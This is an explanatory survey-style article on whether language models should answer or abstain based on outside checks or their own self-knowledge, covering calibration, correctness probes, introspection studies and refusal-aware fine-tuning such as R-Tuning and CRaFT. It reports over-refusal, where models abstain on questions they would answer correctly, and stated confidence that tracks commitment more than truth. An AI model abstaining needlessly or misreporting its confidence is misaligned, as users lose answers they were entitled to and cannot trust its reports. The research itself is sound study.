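# Training and testing language models to answer or abstain by outside checks instead of self-knowledge

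## What it means to check an answer from outside the model

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever a user types, and people now use such models to look things up. A model can produce a false answer as fluently as a true one. Developers would like it to answer when it is right, and otherwise to abstain (decline to answer) or hedge (give a weaker answer or state a degree of confidence). A model's own assessment of its knowledge is an unreliable guide to which of these it should do, so researchers also use external validation, which means judging its answers by something other than its own report, such as a document or a reference answer (the answer that a labelled dataset records as correct).

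In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Tauman Kalai's own birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model could have hedged truthfully with "Sometime in autumn" or abstained with "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats some hedged replies as partial abstentions, but it helps to distinguish the two because a hedge still makes a claim that can be false.

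The words "if you know" leave the model to decide whether to answer. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves that decision to the model but gives it more guidance. It asks for an answer with a confidence score, lists five principles (including truthfulness and making no assumptions without evidence), and states how responses will be scored. In the main experiment, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, which exceeds 0.4 when p exceeds 0.7. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore answer only when it was more than 70% likely to be right. Zong and colleagues do not claim that models reason this way, and nothing in the prompt can correct a model whose estimate of p is badly off.

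An outside check on the birthday question could take several forms. A developer could compare the model's date with the recorded one and use the result in training. A separate program could score the date and replace it with "I don't know" if the score is low. Or the system could search for a page that gives Kalai's birthday and compare the model's date with it.

### The knowledge norm and the KK principle

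Timothy Williamson defended the knowledge norm in 1996 and again in 2000. It is the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. The norm fits much of ordinary talk, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. Someone who doesn't know the answer to "Was Kalai born in June?" naturally replies "I don't know", even though the question was about Kalai, not about what anyone knows. And a speaker who retreats to "I think so" or "probably" when challenged has replaced the original claim with a weaker one. Under the norm, then, a speaker who does not know can still abstain or hedge. Zong and colleagues cite Williamson's norm as a reason for a model to abstain.

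The KK principle is the thesis that whoever knows something also knows, or is in a position to know, that they know it.

Together, the KK principle and the knowledge norm seem to require any speaker to have self-knowledge. If a speaker cannot tell which of its answers amount to knowledge, the KK principle implies that none of them do, because knowing would have put the speaker in a position to know that it knew. The knowledge norm then forbids the speaker to assert any of them. A language model with no reliable access to what it knows would be in this position, however often it was right. Outside checks might improve its answers without giving it that access, and the norm would still forbid it to assert them.

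Both premises have opponents. Reliabilists, for example, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* points out that, on this view, someone may know a thing with no way of finding out that they know it. Whether the process is reliable is then an empirical question. Grading a model's answers against a set of references is one way to investigate it, so it matters what exactly is outside the model when developers check it.

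### Labels, decisions and evidence

The labels can come from outside the model, by grading its answers against reference answers. The grades are then used for training or measurement. One training method, TruthRL, gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. After training, the model answers or abstains without access to the reference answers.

Grading an answer can take judgment. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 hard factual questions, includes a question about the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty counts as not attempted. Another language model assigns these grades. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*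 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses language models as judges, with different ones for training and testing so that a model cannot score well on the test by exploiting the quirks of the judge used to train it. An "external" check is therefore outside the model that answers but may still rely on another language model, and any mistake in the reference or by the judge carries over into the label.

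The decision to abstain can also be made outside the model. In what Zhang and colleagues call selective answering, the model always produces an answer, and a confidence estimator (any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be correct) rates it. If the score falls below a threshold, the user gets an abstention instead. The developer can move the threshold without changing the model, so one model can serve a trivia game and a pharmacy with different thresholds. Training a model to abstain, as TruthRL does, puts this decision inside the model.

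The last outside source is evidence, meaning documents that the system consults when it answers. Evidence can bear directly on the question a user has just typed. For example, a page that gives Kalai's birthday supports a particular answer, though the page may be wrong or about another Kalai. Labels always concern other questions, because nobody holds a reference answer to the new one, so they support the new answer only by showing how well the model did on those other questions.

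A method can be external in one of these respects and internal in another. The correctness probe, for example, is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. To build one, Zhang and colleagues collected a model's answers to training questions and graded them against the reference answers. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last word fragment of each answer. The probe's estimated probability of correctness serves as the confidence score. The labels come from outside the model and the decision is made outside it, but at answer time the probe uses only the model's internal state and no outside documents.

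Semantic entropy, another estimator that Zhang and colleagues tested, needs no labels to compute its score. It draws ten more answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely they vary. For a question about a birthday, the uncertainty score is highest when all ten dates differ and zero when they are all the same. DeepSeek-V3's three dates would have looked suspicious under this test, but a model that repeated one wrong date ten times would pass. The decision is made outside the model, but all of its input comes from the model. When a system instead fetches a document and has the model judge whether it supports the answer, the evidence is external but the decision is the model's.

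This also matters for the philosophical argument, because it is not obvious who the speaker is. A probe is an outside check if the speaker is the model alone. If the speaker is the whole system the user addresses, including the probe, then the system does monitor itself in a sense, but only because people with an answer key built the probe.

### Coverage, risk, over-refusal and calibration

The idea of a system that may decline to answer is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given how much harm a rejection and a mistake would each do. Two measures come from that work. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those 50 wrong has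 50% coverage and 20% risk.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The benchmark grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). The table below restates the results as counts out of 100 questions. Its middle column is a hypothetical case, added for comparison, in which about half of o4-mini's answers are withheld at random.

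| Out of 100 questions | o4-mini | o4-mini, half its answers withheld at random | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 12 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 36 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 | 52 |
| Coverage | 99% | 48% | 48% |
| Risk (wrong out of answered) | 76% | 75% | 54% |
| Accuracy (right out of all) | 24% | 12% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong out of all) | 75% | 36% | 26% |
| Right answers withheld | at most 1 | 12 | unknown |

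The model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made nearly three times as many errors. This is possible because accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

The hallucination rate has the opposite fault, since it treats an abstention like a right answer. Random withholding cuts o4-mini's rate from 75% to 36%, and yet no decision in the middle column is any better than a coin toss. The risk shows as much: apart from rounding, it has not moved. Subtracting one measure from the other does not help either. Accuracy minus hallucination rate rises from −51 to −24 through the same coin tosses. Jackson and colleagues rank models by a score of this kind and concede that a model which abstained on all 6,000 questions would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in their first ranking. (None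 came close to doing so; the most reticent attempted 42%.)

The term "hallucination rate" is also used for different quantities. Jackson and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, which for gpt-5-thinking-mini's figures would give 26 out of 78, or 33%. On their benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones, though a reader could easily take the 26% to mean that about three in four of its answers were right. Because the measures differ so much, models rank differently on each. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November 2026 (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score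 (54).

Risk alone is also not enough to compare systems. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They therefore compare systems at equal coverage. The last two columns of the table allow this comparison at 48% coverage, where gpt-5-thinking-mini's risk is 54% and the coin's is 75%. Even then, the newer model's risk may be lower because it produced better answers, not because it chose better which ones to withhold.

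To judge that choice, one has to know the over-refusal, which is how often the model abstained on questions it would have answered correctly. The random gate discarded 12 of o4-mini's 24 correct answers. The cell for gpt-5-thinking-mini is empty because the counts do not include what it would have said on the 52 questions where it abstained. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting abstentions on any answerable question as over-abstention, and Wen and colleagues list a similar measure. But when every question has an answer, this measure would count all 52 abstentions as faults, including those where the model would have given a false date.

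Zong and colleagues make the model give its best guess after every abstention, then grade that guess. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, they first told GPT-5 mini simply to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. It answered 29% of the questions, and 22% of those answers were wrong. The forced guesses showed that it had abstained on 53% of the questions it would have got right. Under the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of the questions and abstained on only 19% of those it would have got right, but 36% of its answers were wrong. The 53% and 19% figures are estimates, because a forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given without being forced.

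Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states, in hedges or scores, and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The table doesn't measure calibration because it records no confidence. But suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini had attached "46% sure" to each of its 48 answers, of which 22, or 46%, were right. It would have been perfectly calibrated, but its scores would have been useless for deciding which answers to withhold, since they were all the same. Zong and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with GPT-5 mini. They compared I-CALM with a plain outside threshold on the model's stated confidence, set so that both answered 56% of the questions. I-CALM's confidence scores were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and correctness of 0.15 on the answers given, against 0.20 for the plain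 threshold. Yet 36% of I-CALM's answers were wrong, against 32% of the plain threshold's.

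## Whether models can tell when they are right

A system that withholds some answers can choose which ones using the model's own confidence or an outside judgment. Which works better depends partly on whether the model has information about its own correctness that an outsider lacks. People often have such information. For example, someone who has forgotten a name usually notices, while an onlooker has to guess. If models have it too, a developer who ignores their self-assessment loses useful information; otherwise, a second model with the same records should judge their answers just as well.

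Much of the research on this question builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They studied two estimates in models of various sizes. For P(True), the model answers a question, then gives the probability that its answer is correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model estimates its chance of success before answering. The second estimate takes training, so the researchers drew 30 answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and trained the model to predict the share that were right.

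A common score for such estimates is the AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) scored 0.86 and was well calibrated. With training on trivia alone, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories, and its estimates on unfamiliar tasks were mostly too low. P(IK) also responded sensibly to new evidence. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

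Kadavath and colleagues recognised that none of this requires self-knowledge, because the model might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, they took two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and compared them on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. On questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. General difficulty cannot explain both results, but the differences are small. They also trained each model to predict the other's record. B predicted its own record better than A did (0.87 against 0.85), but the two tied at 0.86 on A's record.

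### Predicting another model's mistakes

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each learned from a record of graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then predicted success or failure on new questions without seeing the answers. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy.

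Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that forecast success every time would have scored about the same. A second comparison, in which the predictors could also read the answers, is stronger evidence. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, including Llama's own. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better knowledge of the subjects, since it gets 83.5% of the questions right.

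If a model has no special insight into its own answers, one predictor can serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, on the graded answers of eight models. The predictor receives the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. The table compares it with predictors that draw on only one model. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of right answers.

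| Model whose answers are judged | Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B's own P(True), no training | 0.58 | 0.200 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.85 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained on its own record | 0.84 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.87 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | Qwen3-8B, trained on Phi-3-mini's record | 0.85 | 0.026 |
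| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.88 | 0.017 |

The first pair overstates the shared predictor's advantage, because Llama had no training for the task. The other two pairs are fairer comparisons, and the shared predictor still does better, even for a model whose answers it had never seen. In a test of selective answering at 5% risk, coverage was 30.0 percentage points higher with the shared predictor than with Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8 points higher than with a predictor trained on a single model's record.

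Part of this skill comes from judging the answer itself. When Xiao and colleagues gave the shared predictor only the question, without the response, it became less accurate. The wording of the response also helped, beyond the option it chose. The predictor transferred better between models than between sets of questions. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, but its calibration error rose to 0.105. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

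Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their own correctness, has produced similar results. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given their own measured history predicted their behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while an outside model given the same history reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on records of their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

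### Questions on which models differ

A tie between a model and an outside model at predicting the first model's correctness can be misleading if the two mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with correctness probes that read a model's activations at the end of the question, before any answer. For each of three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), they trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question, all to predict whether the first model would answer correctly.

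On the full test sets, the outside probes did about as well as the models' own, except that Gemma's own probe had a small advantage on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

The models had the same outcome, right or wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations perfectly predicts whether Gemma will succeed but detects nothing else. It would also predict Llama's results with about 80% accuracy, which would look respectable even though the probe has no information specific to Llama. Any extra information in Llama's own activations about whether Llama will succeed could therefore easily go unnoticed.

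Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes as they were and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own probe now beat the best outside probe for every model and dataset, by about 5%. That figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes. In AUROC, the advantage is only about 0.02 to 0.03, and neither probe does well. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, their figures for Gemma on TriviaQA imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50, which is chance, for the best outside one. (At the single most informative layer of the network, the advantage was larger, at 0.08.)

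The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now makes its predictions worse. This may account for part of the gap. But the disadvantage could arise only if activations contain information specific to the model that produced them, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show.

They found no such advantage in mathematics. Outside probes did as well or better, even where the models disagreed. This is probably because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model retained from training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can pick up by reading it. The factual advantage was also close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from recall.

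These results fit the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022. Models do seem to have some private information about whether they will recall a fact. But this advantage appears on about a fifth of factual questions and is slight even there, so a better-informed judge may be more useful to a developer filtering ordinary questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes that when models interpret themselves, privileged access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

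### Consistency and truth

An internal signal may also measure something other than correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. Some of this gain may come from a change in measurement, because the researchers took the earlier predictions from the confidence the models stated and the later ones from a probe.

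They then compared the trained estimates with output consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. On medical topics that were absent from the training questions, one model's estimates correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When it reliably picked the same wrong option, its estimates were far too high. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the estimates correlated at 0.99 with accuracy. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training data, the more the estimates followed consistency.

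Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an observer learns by watching someone perform. A model can learn from its graded answers that it is good at division and bad at ophthalmology. On unfamiliar topics, it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. A confident error may therefore leave no internal sign the model could detect. Semantic entropy, which also measures consistency, has the same weakness. The study covered only fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models that reason in writing may do better.

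### Stated confidence and commitment

Users rarely see a probe's output. Any confidence figure they do see is usually one the model has stated in words. Kumaran (2026) tested what such statements predict in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint of what came next. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. Across eight models, the rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Log-probabilities, which reflect how strongly a model favours the option it picks, showed no reliable difference of this kind.

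Confidence ratings could predict whether a model commits to an answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct, even if they were genuine estimates of correctness. If a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some level, its confidence will predict that choice almost perfectly, but will predict correctness less well because confident answers are sometimes wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran took four models that answer without lengthy reasoning and removed from their ratings the part shared with the log-probabilities, which predicted correctness better than the ratings did. If the ratings were genuine but noisy estimates of correctness, only noise should have remained. The remainder still predicted commitment (a median AUROC of 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49).

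This argument assumes that log-probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for models that reason at length because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. The gap between commitment and correctness was just as large in those models, but the innocent explanation is harder to rule out for them.

Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered, before the prompt mentioned the option to abstain. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Altering the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often the model abstained.

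Stated confidence still gives some indication of correctness, because every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But "90% sure" may reflect how likely the model is to stick with its answer more than how likely the answer is to be true. Developers can train stated confidence against actual outcomes, which could make it match correctness more closely.

### Tests of introspection

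A broader question is whether models have what psychologists call metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of the term for language models and conflicting results about whether they have the ability.

The best-known positive result comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To represent a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey subtracted a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capital letters. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything from which they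 could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection in a strong sense:

- **Privileged access.** The model must need its internal states to succeed, so the input alone must not give the answer away.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large could detect tampering very well, but it would not meet this condition.

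Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers derive labels from a model's activations, show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. One set of labels came from a probe that separated ethical from unethical actions. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled labels, so that its categories still corresponded to a direction in the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label. For labels derived in another way, simple classifiers given only the input's word representations, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model. The original successes are therefore not evidence of privileged access, since the model could have inferred the labels from the text.

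Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition by design, because the injected concept is not in the text. Singh and colleagues doubted that models were detecting the injection itself, so they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt says the model is obsessed with some concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injection in this condition too. Even with a separate option for manipulated text, they could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but do not claim that models lack it.

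Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model is shown a teammate's past results and then chooses whether to answer each question or hand it to the teammate, with the aim of maximising the team's score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured how closely the choices followed the model's earlier success on the same questions, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models' choices did follow their earlier success, and newer models did better, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

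In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its previous answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to predict what it would have answered. Some recent models had modest success.

Ackerman's controls can remove only the signs of difficulty that a researcher thinks of, so some of the effect may still come from the question itself. But the main measure is strict, since a model gets no credit for following an internal confidence signal that is wrong.

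The second condition hardly matters for abstention. A model that abstained on the right questions by simple reflex would serve its users as well as one that represented its own ignorance. The KK principle is more demanding, because it concerns knowledge about one's own knowledge.

### From an internal signal to a report

Even when a model's activations contain information, the model may be unable to report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked it which one. Early in the model's training, a probe on its activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model itself answered correctly only 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of its initial training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, compared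 with 99.1% for the probe. But when they disturbed the activations a few layers later in the network, the trained model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

The probe also identified the right sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with the information. This experiment concerned an artificial disturbance, not the correctness of an answer, but the same gap between what a probe can find and what a model can use could exist for any signal.

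*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information available to its self-assessment. A successful correctness probe shows that a model contains information about whether its answers are correct. Ackerman's games suggest that some models use a little of it. A model's "I know this" would be trustworthy only if that information were also available to its self-assessment, and neither result establishes that.

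Agolli argues that a system may even be right to keep a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects. The process that leads it to keep the conclusion may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment cannot use. In that case, withdrawing every rejected conclusion would discard good answers, even if the self-assessment were usually reliable. Training the two processes to agree is not a safe fix, because the self-assessment could learn to approve whatever the system keeps.

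An outside estimator can use signals that the model's self-assessment cannot. A probe on DeepSeek-V3's activations might have flagged all three of its dates for Kalai's birthday, but that would not show that the model could have followed the instruction to answer only if it knew the date.

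## Fine-tuning on questions the model got right and wrong

A model may contain information about its own correctness and still answer every question, because its training did not teach it to abstain. Developers usually finish a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of example prompts and replies. In an ordinary set, every question comes with an answer, even if the model never learned the fact in question, so the model learns to guess.

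In refusal-aware tuning, the developer asks the model every question in a training set and sorts the questions into known and unknown by comparing each reply with the reference answer. The developer keeps the reference answer as the target (the reply the model learns to imitate) for known questions, usually changes it to "I don't know" for unknown ones, and then fine-tunes the model on both. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so the target for that question would become "I don't know".

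New questions get no outside check, so the method works on them only if the questions the model can't answer correctly share a feature it can detect.

### R-Tuning

The method goes back to *R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023). They asked the model each training question once and sorted the questions by whether the reply matched the reference answer. In their main version, each training target contained the reference answer, a question asking whether the model was sure, and then "I am sure" if the model's original reply had matched or "I am unsure" if it had not. The model therefore learned to hedge its answers rather than say "I don't know", but the researchers counted "I am unsure" as an abstention when they measured accuracy.

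The tuned models were more accurate on the questions they were sure about than ordinary models were on all questions. This comparison favors the tuned models because they could skip hard questions. Average precision is a better test. It ranks a model's answers by confidence and is high when the right ones come first. After tuning on half the subjects in MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 on new questions from those subjects, against 51.9 for a copy with ordinary fine-tuning. On the other half of the subjects, it scored 77.4 against 67.4. But on unfamiliar subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions built from templates, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 and its ordinary counterpart 78.1. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure only how well the model hedges.

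When Zhang, Diao and colleagues tuned models on five datasets together, the advantage extended to a sixth, unseen dataset. They concluded that abstaining is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. They also tested models on questions with false premises. LLaMA-13B abstained on 96% of these after R-Tuning and 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But abstaining was correct for every such question, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%.

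A variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without using the reference answers. Much like semantic entropy, it measures how widely the model's answers vary. It asks each question ten times and calculates the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten replies that gave a particular answer. It labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure". R-Tuning-U had higher average precision than R-Tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons.

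R-Tuning-U still includes the reference answers in its targets, but it classifies questions as known by the consistency of the model's answers instead of their correctness, so the model learns to report its own consistency. The method therefore assigns "I am sure" to questions the model answers consistently but wrongly. It also always labels half the questions unsure, whether the model gets 90% of them right or 10%.

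### When a question counts as known

Most later versions keep the reference answers but grade more replies per question. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, R-Tuning, which grades a single reply, has a 70% chance of counting the question as unknown, and a lucky guess is enough to make it count as known. For open-ended questions, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, grade ten replies and count a question as unknown if the share of right replies is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, the same question has an 85% chance of counting as unknown. The version of R-Tuning that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *TruthRL* draws 256 replies and counts a question as unknown only if all of them are wrong, which would practically never happen with this question. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*,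 tested a stricter rule that draws ten replies and discards the question unless all are right or all are wrong, so it would almost certainly discard this one.

The table gives the chance that a question counts as unknown under each rule. The last column is for a hypothetical model that picks a date at random when asked for a birthday.

| Rule | Right 90% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Random date (right 1 time in 365) |
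|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 10% | 70% | 99.7% |
| Ten replies, known if at least half are right | about 0% | 85% | about 100% |
| 256 replies, unknown only if all fail | about 0% | about 0% | 50% |
| Ten replies, discarded unless unanimous | about 0% (65% discarded) | 3% (97% discarded) | 97% (3% discarded) |

Grading a single reply mislabels a tenth of the questions that a model nearly always gets right. The 256-reply rule makes the opposite error, treating lucky guesses as knowledge. A model with no idea when Kalai was born has an even chance of guessing the right date at least once in 256 replies, and the developer would then train it to answer. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses would almost always pass.

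The rules differ partly because they measure different things. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time seems to have learned something about the fact, and fine-tuning on the correct answer may raise that rate. If it doesn't, users who ask the question will get a wrong answer 70% of the time.

Removing doubtful cases helps slightly. An and colleagues trained a probe to separate known from unknown questions and kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from the probe's dividing line. They gave each tuned model a combined score from 0 to 100 for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, their method scored 77.6, compared with 76.2 for the unanimous rule and 75.0 for R-Tuning. Training on the quarter nearest the line gave 73.2.

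### Conflicting labels

Even accurate labels can give a model conflicting training signals. A model may know Einstein's birthday but not Kalai's, yet represent the two questions almost identically because they differ only in a name. Fine-tuning then pushes similar activations towards a date for Einstein and towards "I don't know" for Kalai. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. To measure it, they searched for known questions whose activations were almost identical to those of an unknown question, and found many such pairs across several models and datasets.

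They argue that a tiny change in activations can flip an answer from right to wrong, whereas the model's certainty changes gradually. Their derivation mistakenly treats the probability of the right answer as something that can jump. The function that produces this probability is smooth, so only the choice of most likely answer can jump. The argument is therefore sound for labels based on the model's single most likely reply, but weaker for labels based on probabilities or on many replies.

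A dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer while the labels stay the same. Midway through training, the model may be able to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know". To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues ran a rehearsal in which they fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then asked it all the questions again. With Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, correctness improved on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. However, they define correctness on multiple-choice questions as the probability the model gives to the right option, so even a tiny increase counts as an improvement. On TriviaQA, where they graded actual replies, between 12% and 23% of the questions that started below one half improved, depending on the size of the rehearsal.

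Their remedy, CRaFT, drops every unknown question on which the model improved in the rehearsal. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. The table shows the effect on Llama3-8B-Instruct, tested on MMLU questions it had not trained on.

| Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk | Score |
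|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | 33% | 0 |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 25% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 15% | 34.0 |

The score is the share of right answers minus a multiple of the share of wrong ones. The multiple is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, here about 2. Withholding the original model's answers at random therefore gives a score of exactly 0, so this measure is fairer than accuracy minus hallucination rate.

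On this test, CRaFT made the model abstain more and give fewer right answers, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a cure for over-refusal. The improvement came from better choices about which questions to answer, as the lower risk shows. The gain on TriviaQA was smaller, from 18.8 to 21.5. When selecting training questions, CRaFT favours unknown ones on which the model was uncertain, so the model gets little practice in abstaining where it was confident and wrong.

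### The cost in correct answers

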